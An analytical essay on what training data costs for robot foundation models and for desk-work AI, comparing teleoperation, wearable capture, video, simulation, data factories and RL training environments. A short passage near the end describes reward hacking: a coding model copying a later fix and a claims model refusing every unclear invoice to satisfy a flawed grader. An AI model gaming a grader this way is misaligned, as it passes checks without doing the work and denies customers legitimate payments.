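*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia researchers, tested how far video of people can serve as the general data, using 20,854 hours of footage from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the positions of the wearer's wrists and fingers and converted them into movements for a robot hand with 22 joints. These movements are a rough substitute for the motor commands that ordinary video lacks.

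The team pretrained copies of a model on different amounts of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. It then fine-tuned each copy on robot demonstrations, normally 100 per task, and tested it on five tasks that need finger dexterity, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, with no sign of levelling off.

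Prediction error followed a different formula from Generalist's:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as hours of video, but its formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, so the unit is probably thousands of hours. If so, the error fell from 0.024 to about 0.015 over the range tested, which is equivalent to an α of roughly 0.16 in Generalist's formula. The completion score more than doubled while prediction error fell by less than 40%, which makes it more believable that a modest improvement in GEN-1's predictions could have removed many failures. The paper's formula can't hold indefinitely, because it gives zero error at about three million hours.

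Another group's experiment shows the same pattern. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compares models that learned from none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of 7,831 hours of human video. All five models had the same robot data, simulated data, number of training steps and task demonstrations. Success on four real tasks rose with each additional quarter of the video, including the last, and the first quarter alone helped substantially.

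Zheng and colleagues also tried to teach new tasks with a single robot demonstration, and reached 88% success at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing bottles. They added 100 human demonstrations for the shirt and 100 for each bottle, recorded from the same camera angles as the robot's. The model had already trained on about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data from 344 other tabletop tasks. Without that matched data, or without the big video collection, the models failed.

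Repair services account for 11.5% of the video collection's hours, or about 2,400 hours. Some of that footage may be close to a cobbler's work, and a model pretrained on it would probably start out better at that work than one pretrained only on kitchen footage.

### Varied data beats repeated data

The number of hours is a poor measure of a dataset if every hour looks the same. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by a team at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, shows this most clearly. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The study predates the large robot foundation models, and each of its models learned only one task.

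The team ran its full set of experiments on two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. It collected 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, using a different object in each, then trained models on subsets of this data and tested them with new objects in new places. Adding places and objects kept raising the scores, but adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 combinations of place and object, the scores levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 for each combination.

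Robots trained with this recipe had success rates between 85% and 92.5% on four tasks. Four people gathered the data in an afternoon for the two tasks the team added as a check, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Even these single-task robots depended on general data. On the pouring task, a model whose vision component had first learned from a large collection of images scored 0.90 out of 1, while one that started from nothing scored 0.03.

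Generalizing to new objects was easier than generalizing to new places. When the place stayed the same, eight training objects were enough for scores above 0.8 on unfamiliar ones. A warehouse that wants a robot for one packing bench can therefore collect data cheaply by varying only the cartons. A vendor selling the same robot to a thousand warehouses has to record in many of them. That raises the cost of the data but also H, the hours of work the robot can take over, so the extra recordings may still lower D/H.

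Generalist similarly found, at a much larger scale, that the quality and diversity of pretraining data mattered more than its volume. It compared eight pretraining datasets that different partners had collected in different ways. On tasks that test dexterity, the worst dataset gave errors 4.6% higher than the best. If α were 0.1, closing even a gap this small would take over 50% more data.

The 2024 experiments also hint at the exponent for real performance. The shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of combinations. For placing the mouse, 32 combinations gave a score of 0.93, and the team predicted that 0.99 would take 1,191, though nobody has tested this. Those figures imply an exponent of about 0.5, much better than the one for Nvidia's prediction errors. Even at that rate, teaching a robot to put a mouse on a pad with a score of 0.99 would take 37 times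 as many combinations and, at 50 demonstrations each, about 60,000 demonstrations.

Zheng and colleagues found that prediction error closely tracked how well the robot performed, but the 2024 team found that it often didn't, and relied on scores from human testers. Whichever finding holds more generally, a firm that wants a robot to pack cartons should measure its performance by counting the cartons it packs.

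### What the last failures cost

GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so at a 99% success rate, a robot folding continuously would spoil about three boxes an hour. That may be acceptable if someone nearby can fix a box in a few seconds, but not if each failure stops a production line.

Long tasks are harder, because every step is another chance to fail. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds

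0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

or 61% of the time. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.98% of the time, which allows one failure in 5,000. Resoling a shoe has many steps, and a mistake with the glue can ruin all the later ones.

The calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that notices its mistakes. If it fixed half of its failures on the spot, it would complete the 50-step task 78% of the time instead of 61%. When GEN-1 knocks a washer out of its grip while sorting car parts, it may put the washer down and pick it up again or use its other hand. Such recovery skills may help more than a slightly better first attempt, at least in long tasks.

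Removing the last failures by recording more of the same demonstrations is very expensive. If failures fall with data as the shortfall did in the 2024 experiments, with an exponent of 0.5, going from 99% to 99.9% success takes 100 times the data. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes about 2,200 times the data. A robot that reached 99% with one hour of demonstrations would need 100 hours in the first case and about 2,200 in the second, which is more than a person works in a year.

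### Practice and corrections

Ordinary demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes, which is where a nearly reliable robot needs help. Skilled operators seldom crush a carton, for example, so their recordings seldom show what to do with a crushed one. When the robot makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation it has few or no examples of, and is likely to make another mistake.

Developers have two ways to fill the gap. A person can watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong, which records how to recover from that mistake. Or the robot can practise by itself while a training program reinforces the actions that led to success. Both methods gather data about the robot's own weak points, so an hour of either should help far more than another hour of flawless packing.

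GEN-1 is the best evidence from 2026 that these methods can remove most of the remaining failures cheaply. It combined learning from experience and human guidance with about an hour of robot data, and reached a 99% success rate on tasks where GEN-0 had managed 64%. But Generalist changed the pretraining at the same time and didn't publish the effect of each change separately. It also didn't specify in its announcement whether the hour includes the robot's practice. A firm should therefore plan for at least an hour of robot time, and could need much more.

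Another limit, which better algorithms can't entirely remove, is that failures become rarer as a robot improves, even as each one becomes more informative. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has to run for 100 cycles, on average, to produce one failure to learn from, and at 99.9% it has to run for 1,000. Collecting 100 failures at 99.9% takes about 100,000 cycles, or 69 days of continuous work at one carton a minute.

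If the robot already packs cartons for a paying customer, it produces deployment data, meaning data recorded during paid work, and the customer's payments cover most of the cost of those 69 days. A developer without customers has to pay for packing done only to collect data. This supports Goldberg's advice to get robots into narrow paid jobs early. It also means that common tasks will reach high reliability faster than rare ones. Ten robots packing at that rate would need a week to produce 100 failures, while a small repair shop that resoles ten shoes a day would need 27 years.

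### What newer general models can do

Google DeepMind's latest robot model shows how much a better general model can raise success rates on physical tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it in November as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. Its developers tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on the type of task (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

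Some of the individual gains are much larger. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, at taking down a hanging mug from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. The 0% score on the toolbox lid suggests that the older model lacked that skill altogether. These gains are good evidence that one improved model can help with many tasks at once, but weaker evidence about task-specific data, because success rates don't show how many demonstrations were used.

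The model has also controlled a humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with 96% success. Its 4% failure rate is four times that of GEN-1's best tasks. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a container of ten would be right only 66% of the time. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of trials or the speed of the line, so it is hard to say how close the robot is to replacing a worker.

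General-purpose language models need even less task-specific data. In Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test, the only task-specific help models had was their own notes and code from five practice episodes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor.

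The models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine. So in simulation, tasks whose main difficulty is working out what to do now need almost no task-specific data, but handling awkward or floppy objects still requires it. A model's written notes probably can't capture much of the skill this takes. The perfect scores are also uncertain, since a model that succeeds in ten out of ten tries could have a true success rate as low as 74%.

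Another simulated contest had similar results. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one task, a general model recognised a pot but gripped it badly until it was given an added instruction to hold the handles. That one sentence replaced a demonstration, and it is about as easy to collect as task-specific data can be.

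Earlier research by Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. This suggests that a firm using such a setup needs to collect fewer demonstrations partly because someone else has already trained the controller.

Any estimate will also go out of date quickly because robot control is improving fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every model designed for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November. However, an 80% success rate is still far below what a warehouse would accept.

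### From a pilot to an estimate

With results changing this quickly, a firm does better to measure its own task than to borrow a number from someone else's. In a hypothetical example, a warehouse fine-tunes a robot foundation model on one hour of packing data, and the robot fails on 20 of 100 test cartons. After four hours of data, it fails on 10. Four times the data halved the failures, so the exponent is 0.5. At that rate, cutting failures from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as much data, or 400 hours. The same method works for any task a robot can attempt at all.

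The estimate is much less certain than it looks because each test used only 100 cartons. The standard error, or typical sampling error, is about four failures for the count of 20 and three for the count of 10. If the true figures were 24 and 7, the robot would need only about 36 hours of data. If they were 16 and 13, it would need more than 100 million hours. If each test used 1,000 cartons and gave the same failure rates, the range would narrow to roughly 140 to 1,900 hours.

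The extra hours need to be as varied as the work itself, or the gains will stop early, as they did for repeated demonstrations in 2024. If the robot can practise and learn from corrections, it may need far fewer hours than estimated. Before paying for hundreds of hours, the warehouse can test the estimate by recording another 12, for a total of 16. If the exponent is 0.5, the failure rate should drop to about 5%.

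## Pricing robot data by source

The warehouse in the last example needs roughly 400 hours of packing demonstrations. What they cost depends on who records them, with what equipment, and how much of the recording is good enough to use:

price per usable hour = (operator + supervision + robot + space) ÷ (share of the hour recorded × share of recordings kept)

The costs on top are per hour of the operator's shift. The shares underneath account for time lost to resets, repairs and breaks, and for recordings that reviewers throw away because the operator fumbled or a camera failed. Suppose the costs come to $50 an hour, the station records for half of each hour, and reviewers keep three quarters of the recordings. Each paid hour then produces 22.5 usable minutes, and a usable hour costs

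$50 / (0.5 × 0.75) ≈ $133

At that price, the warehouse's 400 hours cost about $53,000. Companies that sell data collection publish price lists, and a buyer can check those prices by asking the seller for both shares and applying the formula.

### Teleoperation in America and China

An American station probably costs more than the one in the example. Live in the Future, a small technology site, reports that the humanoid maker Figure AI advertises remote operator jobs at $25 to $35 an hour. Many stations also need a second person to reset the scene. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), two people together recorded about 28 minutes of demonstrations an hour.

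The robot adds little to the hourly cost of a station. According to *HumanScale* (2026), a station built on cheap ALOHA arms costs about $20,000, or $3.33 an hour over three years at 2,000 working hours a year. Two operators at $30 an hour each and an assumed $10 an hour for supervision and space bring the total to about $73 an hour.

The share of recordings kept is less certain. *SiMDex* (2026) kept about half of its recordings of industrial assembly, and most of the rejected material came from early sessions, when the operators were still learning. At that rate, a usable hour costs about $310. If the 28 minutes already exclude failed attempts, the cost is closer to $160.

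Robot operators in China earn far less, but the data they collect is not much cheaper. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a newsletter analysis from July 2026, takes its figures mostly from press visits to a data factory in Shanghai run by the robot maker AgiBot. One station there recorded about 200 clips a day. AgiBot's clips average 10.7 seconds, so the station produced 36 minutes of data in a shift of 7.5 to 9.5 hours. Collectors earn 21 to 26 yuan ($3 to $4) an hour, and a comparable humanoid costs 308,100 yuan (about $45,000), which the newsletter spreads over three years. At those rates, a usable hour of data costs 740 to 890 yuan ($110 to $130), excluding supervision and space. Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan ($75 to $150) an hour.

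The Chinese station therefore gets usable data from only 6% to 8% of its shift, compared with 37.5% in the $133 example, and the lower yield cancels most of the savings from lower wages.

The newsletter also gives a much higher estimate. AgiBot's whole site recorded just over a million clips in about its first nine months. For 100 robots, that comes to less than seven minutes per robot per day, at a cost of 3,990 to 4,800 yuan ($590 to $710) per hour of data. A site's first nine months include a lot of setting up, so this probably overstates the cost at a mature site. Still, idle robots add a lot to the cost, so multiplying one good station's output by the number of stations is misleading.

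### What teleoperation has produced

Early datasets were small and slow to make. For RT-1, a Google project, 13 robots produced about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. If those demonstrations were as long as AgiBot's clips, they total roughly 390 hours, or about five minutes per robot per working day. AgiBot's low site-wide average may therefore be closer to normal than it looks.

Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many laboratories. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, call it hard to use because its quality varies widely and its labels are unreliable. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) uses only three of its subsets, about 600 hours in total. It also uses DROID, which has about 500 hours of recordings from a single-armed robot in hundreds of real settings, but most of DROID's tasks are a single step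 of picking something up and putting it down.

AgiBot World, from the Shanghai site, was much larger than earlier datasets. It has about a million demonstrations of two-armed work, totaling 2,976 hours, recorded on a robot that costs $30,000.

In June 2026 Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K, the largest open teleoperation dataset so far, with 3,553 hours covering 195 tasks on cheap two-armed robots. Its 134,806 demonstrations average 95 seconds because they include jobs such as folding paper planes and getting credit cards out of wallets. AgiBot World has seven times as many demonstrations but fewer hours. Because demonstrations vary so much in length, buyers can compare offers better by hours.

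A large dataset doesn't guarantee a working robot either. Allshire and colleagues trained several models on an internal collection of 7,000 hours, which would cost over $900,000 at $133 an hour. The best two completed about a third of their trials on three household tasks. They did well at throwing bottles into a bin but turned all the mugs the right way up in only 1% or 2% of trials.

Most other recent datasets are much smaller. Most of those in the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) hold 20 to 1,000 hours. The nine open datasets used for the Qwen model, some of them simulated, total just over 11,000 hours. Recording that many hours again at $133 an hour would cost about $1.5 million, a small sum for an industry that raises billions, so open robot data is scarce partly because few people have paid for it.

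Teleoperation's great advantage over every cheaper method is that it records the exact commands sent to the robot's motors. Its main weakness is that people move slowly and awkwardly when controlling a robot, and a robot trained only on these recordings will be slow too.

### Wearable capture

Wearable capture means recording people at manual work with handheld grippers, gloves or head cameras, with no robot present. A collector might fold a shirt with handheld pincers while sensors track the pincers' path. Because the pincers are shaped like the robot's, the movements carry over to the robot fairly directly.

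Handheld grippers cost $300 to $800 per collector, compared with more than $50,000 for teleoperation with industrial arms, according to *AoE* (2026). Wages in China are also low. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* describes advertisements offering about 20 yuan ($3) an hour to people who tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes while wearing sensors.

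A collector also spends more of the hour recording. In the virtual try-on experiment, one person filming their own hands produced 45 minutes of demonstrations an hour. If reviewers kept half, the usable share would be 37.5%, the same as in the $133 example. A price of $15 per usable hour would cover about $5.60 of costs per paid hour, enough for a $3 wage and $2.60 of supervision, equipment and processing.

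One collector's earnings suggest that $15 is possible but not guaranteed. Hu (2026), in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, interviewed a former delivery rider who can record more than 200 clips a day and usually earns 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month. Over 22 working days, that is about 1.5 yuan (22 cents) a clip. An hour of his clips would cost $73 in wages alone if each lasted 10.7 seconds, like AgiBot's, or $13 if each lasted a minute. He records jobs such as making sandwiches, so a minute seems more likely.

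Generalist has the best evidence that recordings from wearable devices work as training data. It pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, on recordings from cheap devices worn by people moving at normal speed. GEN-1 still needed about an hour of robot data for each task, so the wearable recordings replaced most but not all of the teleoperation. Handheld pincers can't record a skill that needs five fingers, and a person holding them can reach into places where the robot's arm won't fit.

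### First-person video

The cheapest kind of wearable capture uses a head camera and leaves the hands bare. It costs even less if the wearer is already at work, because the employer is paying the wage anyway.

For simple tasks, this video can be about as useful as teleoperation, or more useful. *EgoLoAF* (2026) trained a humanoid on four tasks that combine walking and handling objects, using either video of a person doing them or the same number of frames from teleoperation. The robot scored 73.1 with video and 74.4 with teleoperation. Collecting the video took one person, while teleoperation took two. The comparison slightly favors video, because the robot trained on it also received hints about where to grasp objects.

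*HumanEgo* (2026) compared mixes of teleoperation and first-person video, each collected in 30 minutes. A robot trained to serve bread with teleoperation alone succeeded in 65% of 40 trials. Success rose steadily as video replaced more of the teleoperation, reaching 95% with video alone. For that task, an hour of video was both cheaper and better than an hour of teleoperation. But serving bread is an easy task, and in both studies people filmed the exact task the robot had to learn.

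It is unclear whether hours of miscellaneous film can teach a robot to work anywhere. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea is not crazy but is "very unproven". Zheng and colleagues' 20,000-hour experiment is a good sign, although their robots still needed some demonstrations of their own. Film doesn't record force, and software has to estimate the position of fingers that are often hidden from the camera.

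Cheaper kinds of data are generally more plentiful. RealOmni-Open, a collection of household work recorded with handheld grippers, has over 13,000 hours according to *RxBrain* (2026), more than the nine datasets behind the Qwen model combined. HumanNet, which is mostly first-person video, has a million hours. The last column below shows what each collection would cost to record again at $133 an hour for teleoperation and $15 an hour for the rest.

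| Collection | Method | Hours | Cost to record again |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Teleoperation | about 390 | $52,000 |
| DROID | Teleoperation | about 500 | $67,000 |
| AgiBot World | Teleoperation | 2,976 | $400,000 |
| ABC-130K | Teleoperation | 3,553 | $470,000 |
| RealOmni-Open | Handheld grippers | over 13,000 | $200,000 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Wearable devices | over 500,000 | $7.5 million |
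| HumanNet | Mostly first-person video | 1 million | $15 million |

The RT-1 figure is surely too low, because robots that record five minutes a day cost far more than $133 per usable hour.

### Simulation and generated data

Simulated practice needs no operators, so its price depends mostly on computing. Nikita Rudin, who runs the robotics company Flexion, considers this decisive. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (2026), he argues that people can only produce demonstrations as fast as they can work, and that every moved shelf or new package type requires more demonstrations. He adds that if a robot always needs new human input, people might as well do the job.

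Flexion sells training in simulation, and Rudin overstates the need for new demonstrations. GEN-1.5 managed some short tasks after watching a person once. Rudin's point about labor is sound, but it applies much less to a robot that needs one hour of data per task than to one that needs hundreds. Semafor's *Apptronik turns robot simulations into reality* mentions worn hardware and slipping feet as things simulators leave out, which add to the contact and friction problems Goldberg described.

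A newer method uses software to generate many demonstrations from a real recording. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a person spends about a minute filming a task and scanning the objects. Software then reconstructs the scene, swaps in similar objects and plans the robot's movements, producing 2,000 demonstrations in about two and a half hours on one graphics chip. Teleoperation took 48 seconds per demonstration. If the chip rents for $2.50 an hour and the teleoperation station costs $50 an hour, a generated demonstration costs about a third of a cent and a teleoperated one 67 cents. The method was tested on placing objects with one arm, which is among the easiest handling tasks.

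Generated data can also be expensive. The virtual try-on method takes a video of a person, replaces the arms and hands with a robot's, and estimates the joint movements from the altered video. The timings for each step add up to nearly 12 minutes of computing on a high-end chip for a 15-second demonstration. An hour of demonstrations takes about 46 hours of computing and costs about $116 at the same rental price, almost as much as teleoperation in the $133 example. The researchers recommend the method for tasks that are expensive to teleoperate. Its price should drop as chips and software improve, but an hour of teleoperation will still take an hour of an operator's time.

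The method also needs two and a half to four hours of teleoperated video of each new robot, recorded once. The movements it estimates include no force data and are too imprecise for inserting tightly fitting parts, and the software can't fix a grasp that the robot's hand can't form. Pressing a glued sole onto a shoe depends on force, so a cobbler's robot would probably still need real demonstrations.

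### Data factories

Local governments pay for much of China's data collection. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) reports more than 40 state-funded training centers, about two dozen of which were fully operational in January. Workers in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons fold clothes or open a microwave door hundreds of times.

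Beijing's Shijingshan District opened a robot data training center with over 100 humanoids in April 2025. The district supplied the building and funding, and a robotics company supplied the machines and staff, according to the Beijing government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025). By October the district also had a 10,000-square-meter center with full-size replicas of 16 workplaces, which the Beijing government calls the country's largest in *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025).

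This public money makes the market price an unreliable guide to cost. If the subsidies ended, 500 yuan might no longer buy an hour of data. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026) lists training centers among the main users of the 12,800 humanoids China built in 2025. That year, the robot maker Leju earned 45% of its main humanoid's revenue from buyers who wanted it for data collection, including municipal development companies. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* concludes that selling robots to the centers is a safer business than running one.

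AgiBot's privately run Shanghai site had 200 machines by May 2026, each with at least one collector. At a station set up as a drinks shop, the collector moves the items before every take and changes the cups and bags every ten takes. Such variation helps robots generalize, but making these changes is one reason a station records only 36 minutes a day. A training ground in Shandong counts only takes that meet its standard towards a collector's daily quota, so collectors bear part of the loss from a fumbled take.

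The main American example is Robot Park in Austin, Texas, which the humanoid maker Apptronik expanded in June to nearly 90,000 square feet. Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026) describes humanoids doing logistics, manufacturing and retail tasks there, partly under remote control and partly on their own. The company has similar operations at Google DeepMind and at customers such as Mercedes-Benz and the logistics firm GXO. Google DeepMind uses the data to train its Gemini Robotics models. Apptronik hasn't published how many hours of data it collects or what they cost, so outsiders can't tell whether an American data factory can match the Chinese price.

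### The people wearing the cameras

Much of the first-person video comes from workers in poorer countries, some of whom don't know what it is for. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons into plastic wrapping at a textile factory in Karur, India. She earns $90 a month working six days a week, or under 40 cents an hour. She had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her the footage would train robots to do her job. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies how technology affects people, calls this exploitation.

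In Bengaluru, the American staffing company Instawork gave market vendors iPhones on headbands. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) reports that the vendors knew the footage would train robots but had only a spoken agreement. One grocer had worked five days and been paid for two.

The online retailer JD.com is working with the local government in the Chinese city of Suqian to collect 10 million hours of data in two years, partly by paying residents to film their housework. A woman in Shandong told Rest of World that she earns 20 yuan an hour filming her chores for six hours a day and can look after her son at the same time. Factories have been less willing to take part, because some owners worry that cameras will slow their workers down.

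Asking workers for consent and paying them for it would add little to the cost of footage. If a factory paid each worker an extra dollar per hour of filming and 37.5% of the footage were usable, each usable hour would cost about $2.70 more. Companies that skip this step risk having to discard the footage if a court or regulator later objects.

Low-wage countries also can't supply every kind of data. Objectways, an Indian company that records people for foreign clients, has built a mock three-bedroom house in Karur, but it also pays Americans to film their own housework. Many Indian households eat from steel plates, and a robot that learned to grip those might crush a ceramic one. If 37.5% of the footage is usable, American footage at $30 an hour costs at least $80 per usable hour, more than five times the $15 estimate.

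The way people film can also reduce the value of the data. *The Gig Workers who are Training Humanoid Robots at Home* (Kim, 2026) describes a Nigerian medical student who makes his bed slowly and carefully to keep his hands in view of the iPhone strapped to his forehead, so the footage doesn't show how people normally make a bed.

### Deployment data

Robots that do paid work can record it at almost no extra cost, because customers are already paying for the work. Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages for postal services and warehouses. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years (about 193,000 hours) of data, 54 times as much as ABC-130K. Collecting that much data at $133 an hour would have cost about $26 million.

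Ambi also used the data to help develop a machine that stacks packages, which is a very different skill from sorting them. But 22 years of package handling still covers a narrow range of objects and movements. Goldberg says companies save little of the data from other factory robots.

A robot has to be useful before anyone will pay for its work. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out, which a warehouse can tolerate. A robot that ruins one shoe in five would never get the work it could learn from. Goldberg recommends engineering the robot for one narrow job first, but that only works if enough customers want that job done.

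Some companies sell the service before the robot is ready. In Beijing, X Square Robot charges 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour home visit, or about $7 an hour. One customer told Rest of World that the robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, while a human housekeeper did most of the chores. If the visit costs the company $20 an hour (an invented figure), the company is paying the remaining $13 for the data. With 37.5% of the hours usable, that is about $34 per usable hour, a reasonable price for robot data from a real home.

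### What closing the gap would cost

Goldberg's 100,000-year gap equals 876 million hours, at 8,760 hours a year. Filling it would cost about $117 billion with teleoperation at $133 an hour, or about $13 billion with wearable capture at $15 an hour.

Time looks like a bigger obstacle than money. According to *Generalist AI*, a third-party summary, the company had collected 270,000 hours and was adding over 10,000 a week. This fits the company's own totals, which rose to more than half a million hours in the next five months. At 10,000 hours a week, filling the gap would take about 1,700 years.

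That estimate assumes that one company does all the work at its current pace. JD.com's plan alone comes to 5 million hours a year, which would shorten the wait to 175 years. If 37.5% of paid hours are usable, closing the whole gap would take about 2.3 billion paid hours, or 1.2 million people working full time for a year. JD.com hopes eventually to involve 600,000 people, and its target of 10 million hours is less than 17 hours each, so nothing physical prevents a much faster pace.

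The $13 billion and the $117 billion would buy different data, since only the teleoperated hours include motor commands. Hiring a million collectors would also push up their wages. But the gap may be much larger than what robots need. The executive who runs AgiBot's data collection estimates that about 100 million hours would give robots general abilities comparable to GPT-3.5, an early language model. He sells data, so he has a reason to make the need look large, but even that many hours would cost only $1.5 billion at the wearable price.

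### Who shares the bill

Suppose a developer spends $13 billion on general data, and a million robots each use the resulting model for 10,000 hours. The data then adds $1.30 to the cost of each hour of work. No single warehouse or repair shop has to justify the $13 billion, and a second million robots would halve the data cost per hour.

Task-specific data costs far less in total, but fewer robots share the cost. The 400 hours of packing data cost $53,000. Spread over a thousand packing robots with the same working life, this adds about half a cent to each hour of work. If 400 hours of data for a rare repair cost the same and only one robot used it, the data would add over $5 an hour. The repair data would probably cost more than the packing data, because someone would have to build the station and train the collectors for that one job.

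Even general data isn't always shared. ABC-130K is free to anyone, but Generalist, JD.com and Apptronik are each building their own collections, so customers may pay several times for recordings of much the same work. But competition does give common tasks more than one supplier. Objectways already records people folding towels and unscrewing bottle lids because many clients want robots that can do those tasks. A repair shop that wants recordings of resoling would have to commission them and pay the full cost itself.

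## Pricing data for specialised desk work

A shoe repair shop has to pay someone to record resoling, but an insurer already has thousands of finished claims files, and its adjusters work on computers that could log every click. The insurer's data is still expensive, because someone has to turn it into examples a model can learn from.

### How a model learns a desk task

Suppose an insurer wants software to check garage invoices against a customer's policy and decide what to pay. A developer can fine-tune a model on demonstrations by experienced adjusters, who work through cases and write down each step.

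The developer can also build a training environment, a simulated workplace or software task with automatic grading. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model has to summarise revenue by region from a table of raw figures. The model tries many times, a program compares each attempt with a reference solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

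The model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already passes at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. If the model never succeeds, the developer has to start with demonstrations or easier tasks.

Tasks also stop being useful when they become too easy, and one suggestion was to drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The insurer would need new tasks as models improve and a new copy whenever its software changes. These renewals belong in D, like the fresh images in the visual inspection example. They undercut the description by Mercor (2025), a data company, of an environment as a way to turn recurring office work into a one-time fixed cost.

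Grading is usually the hardest part. Models find ways to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model might look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. A claims model might learn to refuse every unclear invoice because a badly written grader rewards it.

Some desk work can't be turned into a training environment. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that training requires both a checkable result and a task the model can repeat many times from the same starting point. Invoice checking can be repeated this way, but persuading an angry customer to accept a settlement or winning a court case can't. A verdict may come months later, and nobody can rerun the trial.

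The cheapest method is in-context learning, which only requires the insurer to give the model its claims manual, a few decided cases and access to the policy database. But the model has to read the manual again for every claim. Reading a 150,000-word manual, or about 200,000 tokens, would cost $3 at $15 per million tokens. This estimate is probably too high, since developers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. Still, this method lowers D partly by raising c.

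### What experts and environments cost

The best-known purchase of expert demonstrations is OpenAI's Project Mercury. According to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025), more than 100 former investment bankers earn $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel. Each is expected to submit one model a week and fix any problems a reviewer finds before OpenAI uses it. At an assumed ten hours per model, each model would cost $1,500. A hundred bankers would produce 5,200 models a year for $7.8 million, plus the cost of the reviewers and the recruiting companies' fees.

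Prices for training environments vary far more. The table's price for website copies is from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which says OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. The computing estimate is from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* by Mechanize, a startup that builds environments. RL is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that environments are for. The other prices are from Barber and Denain's interviews.

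| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

At these prices, teaching a model to use the insurer's claims software would cost an estimated $2 million, made up of $300,000 for a faithful copy of the software, $500,000 for 500 tasks at $1,000 each, and $1.2 million for computing. That is nearly 40 times the $53,000 that the warehouse paid for its packing data, although the warehouse was teaching only one task.

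Computing is the largest item and also the least certain. Mechanize assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that an attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and that the developer reuses the task five times:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 5 = $2,400

But $15 per million is closer to what customers pay than to what an AI company spends to run its own model. At a third of that price, computing would cost $400,000 and the whole project $1.2 million. Mechanize also sells tasks, and it uses the estimate to argue that buyers should pay more for them. The argument is still reasonable, because training on a badly graded task wastes the money spent on computing as well as the money spent on the task.

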